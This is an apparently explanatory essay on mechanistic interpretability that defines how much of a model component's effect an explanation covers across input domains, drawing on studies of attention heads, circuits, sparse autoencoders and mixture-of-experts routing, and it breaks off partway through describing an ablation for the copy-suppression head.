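# Checking that an audit has covered every input domain a component handles

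## What an explanation of a component covers, and what it can leave out

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by describing what each part does and testing those descriptions. A description can be right on one kind of text and wrong on another. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied a part of the language model Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". On random passages from the training data, counting up in this way accounted for only 38.2% of the part's help to the model's predictions. Some of the rest came from completing acronyms.

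A safety auditor who has checked an explanation on English prose would like to rely on it when the model writes code or answers in Hindi. Whether that is reasonable depends on the explanation's *coverage*, which is the share of the component's work that the explanation accounts for over a stated distribution of inputs. An *input domain* (or just *domain*) is a set of inputs that share a property the auditor can name, such as code, Hindi text or sums with results above 100.

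*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. No test can try every input, so some doubt always remains about the untested ones.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, digits, and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into each token's probability of coming next. The *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

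Language models are usually transformers, and a transformer is largely a long sum. At each token's position, the model carries a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which starts as a code for the token. In each layer, the model's parts take the stream as input and add their outputs to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that, apart from a rescaling step, each logit is therefore also a sum, with a term for every part that added to the stream.

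An *attention head* moves information between positions. At the current token, the head computes a weight for that token and for each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, an old model common in this literature, has 144 heads across 12 layers.

A *neuron* belongs to the feed-forward block, the other half of a layer, and works on one position at a time. It compares the stream with a learned pattern and passes the strength of the match through a nonlinear function (the simplest sets negative values to zero). It then multiplies a learned list of numbers by the result and adds the scaled list to the stream.

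In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called *experts*, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token. Experts partly divide the work by subject. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found broad domains split among experts with finer specialities, such as Java and front-end web code. But an expert need not have a single subject, and *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each one handles a collection of small, largely unrelated domains.

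Unlike components built into the model, *SAE latents* come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the model's activations, the numbers at some chosen point inside it. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few latents from a large learned list, plus an error term for whatever it fails to capture. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something recognisable, such as "this sentence is a question". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the attention layers of GPT-2 Small and often found fewer than 20 latents active at a time. Even a perfect explanation of every latent would leave out any effect that passes through the error term.

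*Component* covers heads, neurons, experts and latents. *Parallel components* receive the same signal at the same stage, and their outputs are added together.

Adding the outputs of parallel components creates a problem, because a component can contribute to the sum without doing the same job on every input. On a Python file, one head may supply most of a layer's useful output and its neighbours almost none, while on a novel the reverse may be true. This division of inputs among parallel components is *domain partitioning*, and the shares can overlap. A component that does several unrelated things, depending on the input, is *polysemantic*. Sharkey and colleagues count both neurons and attention heads as polysemantic, and this property is a large part of why researchers turned to SAEs.

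### Ablation, patching and circuits

Researchers test whether a component matters on an input by *ablating* it, which means replacing its output with zero, with its average output over many inputs, or with its output on another input. The resulting change in the model's prediction is the component's effect.

Kissane and colleagues used ablation to test whether head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small matters for two different tasks. In one set of prompts, the model has to copy a digit from earlier in the text. In the other, it has to continue the random-looking string at the end of a web link. They ablated the heads in that layer one at a time, and removing 10.2 did the most damage on both sets. An auditor who had looked only at digits could have written a correct, well-tested account of 10.2 as a digit copier without discovering its role in continuing links.

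Ablation shows that a component matters, but not what it does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes this point about polysemantic heads. Knocking one out disrupts all of its functions at once, and the resulting damage doesn't show what those functions are.

*Activation patching* gets closer to showing what information a component carries. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's output, and inserts it into a run on a second prompt. For example, the prompt "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to" calls for "Mary". If inserting a head's output from this prompt into a run on the same sentence with the roles swapped shifts the answer towards "Mary", the head carries information about who gets the salt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual score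 as the shift the patch produces divided by the full difference between the two unpatched runs. A score near 1 means the patch recovers much of the difference, and a score near 0 means it has little effect.

A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections thought to carry out a task. The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's behaviour on a given set of inputs. The salt sentence is an example of indirect object identification, a much-studied task for which researchers worked out by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

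All these numbers depend on how the experimenter ablates components. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the 26-head circuit at 0.956 for faithfulness when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, and at 0.644 when they used outputs from other prompts. The results also depend on whether the rest of the network can respond to the ablation. The 26 heads include backups that copy the name when the main name-copying heads are disabled, so ablating a main head can look less harmful than its normal contribution would suggest. To avoid this, Gould and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average only at the very end of the model, after everything else had run. That measures the head's direct contribution but not its effects through later components.

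### Coverage as a number

An *explanation*, in the sense that matters for coverage, states what a component responds to and what it does in response, precisely enough for somebody to predict the component's output from it. If the explanation is good, then putting the predicted output in place of the real one should hardly change the model's behaviour. Its coverage is

C = Σ p(x) e(x) a(x) / Σ p(x) e(x)

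with both sums running over all inputs x. Here p(x) is the probability of the input, e(x) is the size of the component's effect on it, and a(x), between 0 and 1, is how well the explanation reproduces that effect.

Both e and a can be defined using the loss. Let L be the model's loss on x, L_abl the loss with the component ablated, and L_exp the loss with the component's output replaced by the predicted output. Then e(x) = |L_abl − L|, and a(x) = 1 − |L_exp − L| / |L_abl − L|, with negative values of a(x) set to zero. Inputs with e(x) = 0 drop out of both sums.

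Suppose a head matters on two domains and nowhere else. Domain A makes up 2% of tokens, and the head's mean effect on the loss there is 0.5. Domain B makes up 0.1% of tokens, and the mean effect there is 4.0. Removing the head there typically cuts the probability of the right token by a factor of about 55. The auditor can fully explain what the head does in A but has no explanation of what it does in B.

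| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 2% | 0.1% |
| Mean effect of the head | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Share × effect | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Share of the head's total effect | 71% | 29% |
| Explained? | yes | no |

The explanation covers 95% of the inputs on which the head matters (2 out of 2.1), 71% of the head's effect (C, 0.010 out of 0.014), and one of the head's two domains. All three figures are correct, but the 95% would look best in a report.

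The share of inputs overstates the explanation's coverage because it counts tokens where the head barely matters the same as tokens where it decides the answer. The share of domains is easy to inflate. If A is split into nine smaller domains, the explanation covers nine domains out of ten, though nobody has learned anything new. C is the most informative of the three figures, but it depends on p. If the same model is used as a coding assistant, where domain B makes up, say, 1% of tokens instead of 0.1%, C falls to 20% (0.010 out of 0.050) even though the head and the explanation are unchanged.

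C is also an average of the coverage in each domain, weighted by that domain's share of the head's effect, so it combines figures that an auditor may want to keep apart. The original explanation reproduces 100% of the head's effect in A and 0% in B, which gives a C of 71%. An explanation that reproduced 71% of the effect on every input would have the same C. Computing coverage separately for each domain distinguishes the two, so an auditor concerned about domain B needs the figure for B alone.

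C also isn't lowered by false alarms, where the explanation predicts activity but the component has no effect, because e(x) is zero on those inputs. This makes C closer to recall than to precision.

Some published results use measures similar to C. The 38.2% for the successor head is an example, if every case of counting up is treated as fully explained. Kissane and colleagues score their SAEs by *loss recovered*, which is C without the absolute values and the cut-off at zero. Without these, the product e(x)a(x) simplifies to L_abl − L_exp, and the whole formula becomes the average of L_abl − L_exp divided by the average of L_abl − L.

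Calculating loss recovered from averages requires only three average losses, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If an explanation loses the head's whole effect on one token and overshoots by the same amount on another, the loss recovered is still 100%. Averaged scores can overshoot in practice, as when two of the automatically found circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on the names task had faithfulness of 1.167 and 1.486, where 1 means matching the model.

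In their survey, Barez and colleagues define *behavioural coverage* as the fraction of a behaviour's inputs on which the chosen components have an effect above some threshold. This is easy to confuse with C because the names are similar, but C starts from the component rather than a behaviour. A head could score 100% for behavioural coverage of digit copying even if digit copying made up only a tenth of what the head does. Barez and colleagues also criticise studies for often reporting results on hand-picked examples or narrow samples, and say they may leave out coverage statistics and failures.

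### Narrow explanations and incomplete ones

An explanation of a component can fall short because it holds only on a narrow distribution of inputs, or because it holds broadly but leaves part of the component's effect unexplained. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, said in a forum discussion that he was "much more worried about explanations only holding on narrow distributions" than about incomplete global ones, because the goal is to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those already examined.

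Part of the argument is an anecdote. In Anthropic's early days Olah looked into how language models do arithmetic, using nothing but arithmetic expressions. Patterns popped out right away and a partial story began to form. Back on the full training distribution, the story fell apart: the components that seemed to be doing arithmetic were doing other things too, and often *primarily* other things. (By Olah's own account this was a very casual investigation, so it is an illustration more than a result.)

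Another argument for global explanations is that people can work out more from them. Olah compares two ways to describe proteins that compete to bind. A table of binding affinities is a global account, while a table of which proteins block which others in practice covers only the mixtures that actually occur. Anyone who has the affinities and knows what is in the mixture can derive the blocking table. But they can't derive the affinities from the blocking table, which is also no help when a new protein appears.

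The opposing view in that discussion was that a model's internals depend so closely on facts about its data that explanations should take the distribution as given. In support, one participant asked whether the explanation of *induction heads* also came from looking at one kind of input, since these heads do other things as well. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence: having seen "A B" earlier, they predict "B" after the next "A". Olah moderately disagreed, arguing that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and that "mostly" one thing is good enough for many purposes because interference from the other jobs stays mild. The evidence was an informal look at many random examples from the dataset. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the head's effect, over broad data, the named job accounts for. That is a question about C, and an informal look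 can't settle it.

Olah also separates a component that does several things from one that somebody has described badly. Suppose a researcher reports that a neuron detects golden retrievers, but it actually detects floppy, U-shaped ears on several breeds of dog. The neuron does only one thing, and the researcher misidentified it. Both cases lower a(x) on some inputs, and C can't distinguish them. The fix for the dog neuron is a better single explanation, whereas Head 10.2 needs a second explanation in addition to the first.

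Olah's ranking seems right for most auditing purposes, mainly because an auditor can see when a broad explanation is incomplete. Here C is 71%, so the auditor knows that 29% of the effect is unaccounted for and can look for it. A narrow explanation can score 100% on its own data, which leaves no visible gap to investigate.

But a broad distribution offers less protection when the dangerous inputs are rare. If domain B in the example shrank to 0.001% of tokens, C over the broad distribution would rise to 99.6%. The head would be just as decisive on B, and the auditor would still have no explanation of what it does there.

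### Why a good score on one dataset stays on that dataset

The auditor's dataset determines p in the formula. If the dataset contains no inputs of a certain kind, p(x) = 0 for those inputs, so their terms vanish from both sums and their values of a(x) don't affect the score. If the dataset contains only domain A, the explanation in the example scores 100%, whether coverage in deployment is 71% or 20%. Collecting more examples of A gives a more precise estimate of coverage on A, but not an estimate of coverage in deployment.

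This is close to the normal procedure, even among careful researchers. Barez and colleagues describe circuits research as defining a capability by a dataset of prompts and counting a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on those prompts. One decent reason to work this way, which Olah grants, is that restricting attention to a narrow distribution allows a lot of progress. The explanation may also hold in another domain, particularly if the same mechanism operates there, but the score on the original prompts isn't evidence either way. Finding out requires a separate test on the other domain.

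An average can hide a circuit's failures even on inputs in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues asked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. GPT-2 Small makes few mistakes on the names task, 225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts, so they barely affect an average over all prompts. The 26-head circuit, which has a faithfulness of 0.956, gave the same answer as the model on only 15.2% of the prompts that the model got wrong. On the rest it gave the right answer, so it doesn't explain why the model gave the wrong one. Four circuits for the task agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

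Some of this gap could be an artefact, since errors tend to happen where two answers are nearly tied and a small discrepancy flips the result. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice settings but persisted in every configuration of the names task that they reported. They closed much of it by adding 63 more combinations of head and position to the circuit. This raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. So the model's errors depended on computations in heads that the original circuit had left out, and the high faithfulness score did not reveal this.

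Even small changes to the prompts can expose the problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of the same task can have low faithfulness on each other's variants and share few connections. A formal guarantee doesn't solve this. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a method for proving that a circuit stays the same under a bounded number of edits to the dataset that produced it. This helps guard against flukes of sampling, but the guarantee is still relative to the dataset, and the paper warns that people may mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

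## How experts in a routed model divide inputs, and why

A researcher has to ablate a head or a neuron to find out which inputs it matters on. In a mixture-of-experts model, anyone who runs the model can learn part of this about each expert without ablation, by logging which experts the router picks for each token. The experts it doesn't pick add nothing to the layer's output, so their effect e(x) on that token is zero. The log doesn't show how much the picked experts contribute or what they do.

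### From competing networks to routers

The idea of dividing inputs among experts is older than language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a system of separate networks, each of which learned to handle a subset of the training cases. When trained to tell vowels apart, the system divided the task into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. Jacobs and colleagues presented the method partly as a version of competitive learning, in which units compete for each training case and the winner learns most from it.

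Another network, the gate, selected the expert for each case. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, tested the design on a harder vowel task and found that the division of cases among experts depended strongly on what information the gate received. In modern models too, an expert's share of the inputs reflects the information the router receives, and it needn't match subjects that a person would name.

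In a modern language model, the router sees the residual stream x at one token's position. The layer then does four things:

1. It computes a score for each expert i, h_i = w_i · x, where w_i is a list of numbers learned for that expert.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, g_i = exp(h_i) / Σ exp(h_j), where the sum runs over all the experts in the layer.
3. It keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest.
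4. It runs those k experts on x and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its g_i.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The first two experts run, and the layer's output is 0.64 times the first one's output plus 0.24 times the second one's. (Some models rescale the two weights to sum to 1, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27.)

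Two models come up repeatedly below. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses 4 of them for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B, a fully open research model, has 64 per layer and uses 8. The average expert in both models therefore processes 12.5% of tokens.

Each score measures only how far x points in one learned direction. Many different features of the text can push x in that direction, and they don't need to have a subject in common.

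### Why parallel components divide the work

Experts start out with random weights. If one happens to do slightly better on code, training makes the router send it more code, which increases its lead. The same feedback can also leave a few experts with almost all the inputs and the others barely trained. To prevent this, developers usually add a *load-balancing loss*, a penalty for using the experts unevenly.

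Components can also divide the work without a router. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, worked out mathematically how parallel heads learn in a very simplified model. In each sequence, one token carries a signal and the others are pure noise, and the heads have to pick out the token with the signal. In one version, part of the signal is the same in every sequence and part flips sign at random.

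All the heads first learn the constant part and are nearly interchangeable at this stage. They later diverge along the flipping part, so different heads suit different signs. This split grows out of small random differences that are present from the start or introduced by the training updates. If x has D entries, the heads need on the order of D examples to learn the constant part and more, on the order of D log D, to start specialising.

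This model of attention heads uses artificial data and has no router, so it can't show what the experts in gpt-oss-20b do. But it shows that ordinary training can produce a division of labour, and that a component's shared and specialised work can develop at different times.

### One broad domain or many small ones

*RouterInterp* compares two hypotheses about what each expert handles. Under the *domain specialisation hypothesis*, an expert handles one coherent domain, such as medical text. Under the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*, it handles a collection of micro-domains with little in common. Micro-domains are the smaller topics that make up a domain, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures within medical text. One expert in the study handled both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

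An auditor would prefer the first account to be true, because they could then learn something about everything an expert does by sampling from its one domain. If the second is right, they could test the expert thoroughly on herbs and spices and learn nothing about how it handles preprocessor directives.

Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so some experts must take several. The case for the second account starts from this fact, but the fact doesn't favour either account, since an expert with ten micro-domains could have ten related ones. The argument also leaves out combinations of experts. A layer that picks 4 experts out of 32 has 35,960 possible combinations, and a micro-domain could have a combination to itself even though it shares every expert in it with other micro-domains.

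Research on small artificial networks has found that they can store more features than they have neurons (*superposition*). Features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference, because the network seldom has to use both at once. *RouterInterp* extends this argument to experts. One expert can handle both recipes and C code with little confusion because they rarely appear in the same token's context, while anatomy and diseases would interfere with each other because they often appear together.

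That seems plausible, but it covers only the drawbacks of sharing. Related micro-domains may also benefit from sharing an expert, since an expert trained on anatomy can learn about diseases more easily. Results from artificial networks don't establish which effect is larger in a trained router, so that has to be measured.

A third argument is based on load balancing. A training batch with only a few documents covers only a few subjects. If the load-balancing penalty still requires all the experts to be used evenly, the router has to spread each subject's tokens widely, and every expert ends up with some tokens from every subject.

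The small-batch explanation is weak for at least one of the two models tested. OLMoE's developers trained it on batches of about 4 million tokens, which are large enough to cover many subjects. Small batches could still matter if the training code computed the penalty over small slices of each batch. But OLMoE's experts are about as mixed as those of gpt-oss-20b (whose batch size OpenAI hasn't published), so a small batch can't be the general explanation.

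### Counting the domains of an expert

*RouterInterp* tests the hypotheses using SAE latents as proxies for micro-domains. For each expert, the method takes the margin by which the expert makes or misses the top k, and estimates how much removing each latent would lower that margin. It ranks latents highest when they raise the margin much more on tokens the expert receives than on other tokens.

The study took the 20 highest-ranking latents for each expert. A language model described each latent, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert has a single coherent domain, all 20 of its latents should fall into one group. If its micro-domains are unrelated, the number of groups should approach 20. Drawing 20 latents at random from 50 equally large groups would cover about 16.6 groups on average (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)).

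The average was 11.3 groups in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, the deepest layer tested in each.

These numbers are strong evidence against each expert having one coherent domain. Predicting exactly one group per expert is a harsh test, because a broad subject could span several of the 50 groups. But if the 32 experts divided the groups without overlap, they would have fewer than two each on average, far below 11.

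An expert's micro-domains are somewhat related, since the measured values lie about a third of the way from the random value towards 1. It is hard to say how closely related they are. The random value of 16.6 assumes groups of equal size, and unequal groups would lower it, bringing it closer to the measured values. The selection rule could have the opposite effect. It assigns each latent to only one expert, so when two experts respond to the same latents for code, one of them has to fill its list with other latents, and that list may look more varied than the inputs the expert handles.

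Like any count of domains, this one doesn't measure how much each is used, so an expert that handles inputs from 11 groups may still get most of them from two.

*RouterInterp* used a cruder test that does not involve SAEs. It ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal text and code, through gpt-oss-20b, then compared each source's share of an expert's tokens with its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means that the expert receives the source at the average rate. The ratios clustered around 1 in an early, a middle and a late layer, though some experts received code or scientific papers at a much higher rate. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very large. The developers of Mixtral, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, had also found little variation by source. These results rule out experts that match the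 labelled sources, but the test would not detect a domain that cuts across sources, such as lists or quotations.

### What a score of 0.49 leaves out

If an expert has many small jobs, a usable explanation has to list them. A method also called RouterInterp writes such lists. It takes the 45 highest-ranking latents for an expert and collects passages where each latent is active, some that the router sent to the expert and some that it didn't. A language model then turns the passages into a description of when the router picks the expert.

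To score a description, a second language model read it alongside 100 new passages with certain tokens highlighted. In 15 passages the highlighted tokens had gone to the expert, and in the other 85 the expert had received no tokens. The second model had to predict which passages had sent tokens to the expert. The score is F1, which combines *precision* (the share of predicted cases that were real) with *recall* (the share of real cases that were predicted).

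| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert's output is strongest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |

For gpt-oss-20b, 0.49 is a clear improvement on 0.30, which is barely better than answering "active" every time. But the descriptions still lead to many errors. One version had an average precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. At those rates, a description would catch about 10 of the 15 real cases and raise about 11 false alarms.

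Some of the shortfall may come from putting the pattern into words. A simple statistical classifier that used the latents directly reached an F1 of 0.73 in layer 12, but it had to predict single tokens, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Longer descriptions do better, with diminishing returns. Going from 25 latents to 45 lengthened the description by about 90 tokens and raised the score by 0.03.

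Even a perfect score would not mean full coverage. The descriptions state when the router picks an expert but not what the expert then does, and the test weights every passage equally, regardless of how much the expert changes the model's prediction there, so none of the figures in the table can be read as a value of C.

The third row of the table shows how much the choice of test passages can matter. The method's developers had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. They tested on an even mix of passages where the expert was most active and passages where it wasn't, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. *RouterInterp* used a more realistic mix and a stricter scorer, and the method scored 0.38. In OLMoE, 19% of the method's descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. Because the mix and the scorer changed together, it isn't possible to say how much of the drop comes from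 each.

### The same experts in every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to undercut both hypotheses. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts per layer) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts, plus two that are always on), using inputs from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

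For each domain and layer, the experts were ranked by their average router probability. An expert joined the layer's *standing committee* if it was in the top k for more than 80% of the domains and no other candidate beat it on both average rank and consistency. The committees had one to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. In all three models, the top-k lists of two domains overlapped by about 0.87 on average, measured as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either.

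In Wang and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, the committee had more than half of the routing weight in 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 layers, 5 of Qwen3's 48, and none of OLMoE's 16. These results are more modest than their claim that the committee captures most of the routing weight.

A bigger problem is that, by default, they recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each input. In a multiple-choice prompt, that token is often the same piece of formatting whatever the subject, and the model's next task, picking a letter, is the same too.

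The measured inequality between experts fits this explanation. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when a few get all of it. If the router always picked the same k of E experts and weighted them equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E. That gives 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3, and the observed averages were slightly higher, at 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. So the router apparently picked nearly the same experts every time at the last token of an exam question. If load balancing had worked at all, the router could hardly have done this over whole texts.

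To check that the result didn't depend on the exam format, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. They again found small committees, with between 12% and 66% of the weight. But the members were mostly different:

| Layer | Committee on exam questions | Committee on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19, 46, 51 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
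| 11 | 28, 43, 54 | 16 |
| 19 | 4, 14, 47, 61 | 4, 6, 22, 25 |
| 25 | 1, 44 | 5, 25, 39 |

Of the 14 layers with results for both exam questions and web text, 8 had one expert on both committees and 6 had none, so experts from the exam committees filled 8 of the 28 places on the web-text committees. That is more than chance would give, so a few experts probably do work on nearly everything. But the committee as a whole changes with the kind of text, even though it is stable across exam subjects. A researcher who had tested only exam questions would have misidentified most of the experts on the web-text committees.

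Wang and colleagues also tested whether the committee matters. Blocking it in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct exam answers from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and raised the share of questions with no answer from 3% to more than a third. These effects are large, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare them with the effects of blocking other experts, chosen at random or equally busy. The test shows that the model needs its busiest experts on exam questions, but not that those experts do the same job in each subject.

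### Different neurons inside the same expert

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, which needn't all work on the same inputs. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for domain specialization among these neurons in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used nine groups of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, plus code.

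Each neuron's importance for a group is

I = ‖w‖ × √(Σ (p a)²)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the group. Here a is the neuron's activation, p is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the expert is idle), and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the stream. The score measures how much a neuron writes, whether or not what it writes changes the answer.

The researchers split the documents in each group into two halves and picked the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. The two halves of a group shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while two different groups shared only 15–24%. About 6% would overlap by chance.

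Routing alone could produce some of this, because two groups that use different experts will automatically use different neurons. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated that different groups would share 29–49% of their top neurons if each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every group. The real overlap was well below this in every model. So when two domains use the same expert, they tend to rely on different neurons inside it. The interference argument depends on roughly this kind of separation within an expert.

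Format mattered as well as subject. Free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. This is another reason not to infer much about ordinary text from exam results.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether vocabulary explained the differences between domains. They repeated the comparison using only the tokens that appeared in every group (6 to 11, depending on the model). Overlap between groups rose, from 24% to 48% in OLMoE, so vocabulary explains some of the difference. But 74–91% of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained, so the same token uses different neurons in a medical text and in code.

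They then went back to whole experts and looked at each group's exclusive neurons, meaning those that made the top list for that group only. If code accounts for 10% of these neurons in a layer but 30% of those in a particular expert, that expert is *enriched* for code by a factor of 3. An expert can't be enriched for every group just by being busy, because its shares have to add up to 100%. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given group, and they held 66–83% of that group's exclusive neurons.

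The router selected these experts more often for new text from the same group than for text from other groups. In Qwen3, they received 40% of the routing choices for their own group and 14% for other groups. In OLMoE, the shares were 30% and 17%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the oldest model, the difference was under 4 percentage points, so the strength of the division varies a lot between models.

Ablation gives some evidence that the important neurons affect what the model can do. Removing the top 10% of neurons for chat-style multiple-choice questions cut Qwen3's accuracy from 70% to 49% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, which is no better than guessing. Removing the same number of neurons with low scores across all domains resulted in 72% accuracy.

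This division appears early in training, but its details keep changing. In OLMoE, neurons overlapped far more within groups than between them after 20 billion tokens. Yet the ranking of neurons at the end of pre-training correlated at only 0.34 with the ranking at the first checkpoint. The ranking of experts changed less from one checkpoint to the next than the ranking of neurons did, so a log of expert use can look stable while the work inside the experts shifts between neurons.

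### Whether all three can be right

The measurements are compatible. *RouterInterp* measures which features make the router pick an expert, Wang and colleagues measure which experts get the most weight, and Zhou and colleagues measure which neurons write the most. An expert could rank near the top in every exam subject, receive varied micro-domains, and use different neurons for each. The test on 16 text sources doesn't rule this out, because an expert that receives 40% of the tokens from every source and one that receives 4% both have a ratio of 1.

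Qwen3 and OLMoE are in both studies, and over whole texts both models clearly send different domains to different experts more often than the experts' overall use would explain. This contradicts the claim that specialisation is an illusion. The exam result is best read as a finding about the last token of exam questions. It gives weaker evidence of a few general-purpose experts beyond that token.

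All three count against the idea that each expert has one coherent domain. It is still uncertain whether an expert's micro-domains are as unrelated as they look. The nine groups of text are too broad to tell, since herbs and preprocessor directives would simply be counted as "chat" and "code". English descriptions may also be the wrong way to judge. *RouterInterp* leaves open whether the router groups inputs that need the same processing but look different to a reader. For instance, herbs and preprocessor directives might both come in lists with a fixed form, and the expert might handle that form. One good explanation could then cover what looks like a dozen jobs. Nobody has yet run the test that would decide this, which is to compare what an expert does to the stream in each of its micro-domains.

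Until then, evidence that an expert takes part in one task shouldn't count as evidence that it does nothing else. Other researchers have found experts that respond mostly to one language, and have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its coding ability. But as *RouterInterp* points out, an expert that often handles Spanish can still spend most of its time on other things. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts matter much more than others for whether a model behaves safely, and that retraining them makes the model safer, but these experts may also do other things.

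## Single attention heads followed across the whole training distribution

Attention heads have no router, so there is no routing log to start from. Researchers name many heads after the task they were studying when they found them. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this habit, partly because heads can be polysemantic. In a few studies, researchers instead pick one head and examine what it does across a broad sample of text like the model's training data.

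### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, across the whole training distribution. The head had already turned up in two narrow tasks, where it seemed to hurt the model's predictions. In the names task, it lowered the score of the correct name. On repeated strings of random tokens, it lowered the score of the token that would continue the repetition, which is the opposite of what an induction head does.

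McDougall and colleagues traced both results to one mechanism, *copy suppression*, which has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word.
3. L10H7 lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

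On this account, the head suppresses copying in general. It has no special role in either task, but copying happens to give the right answer in both.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. The researchers took the 5% of predictions where L10H7 helped most, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In a sample of these, 80% fitted the three steps: a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head ran, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most.

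The researchers found other evidence in the head's learned weights, which they used to calculate what the head would do if it attended to a position that carried information about only one token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". In a similar calculation for step 2, they found that, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other.

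Calculations like these don't use a dataset, so they cover words that a sample of text might never contain, which helps an auditor worried about untested inputs. But they leave out the information about context that positions in real text also carry. The suppression result still held up reasonably well on real text. When L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time. The idealised picture of attention held up less well in a later test.

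### Measuring the effect explained

To find out how much of L10H7's work is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else. The ablation edits the head's sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to in two ways:

1. It ranks the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them just before L10H7 runs. It keeps the contributions of the top 5% and replaces the others with averages.
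2. From each contribution it keeps, it retains only the part that lowers the logit of the token the contribution came from.

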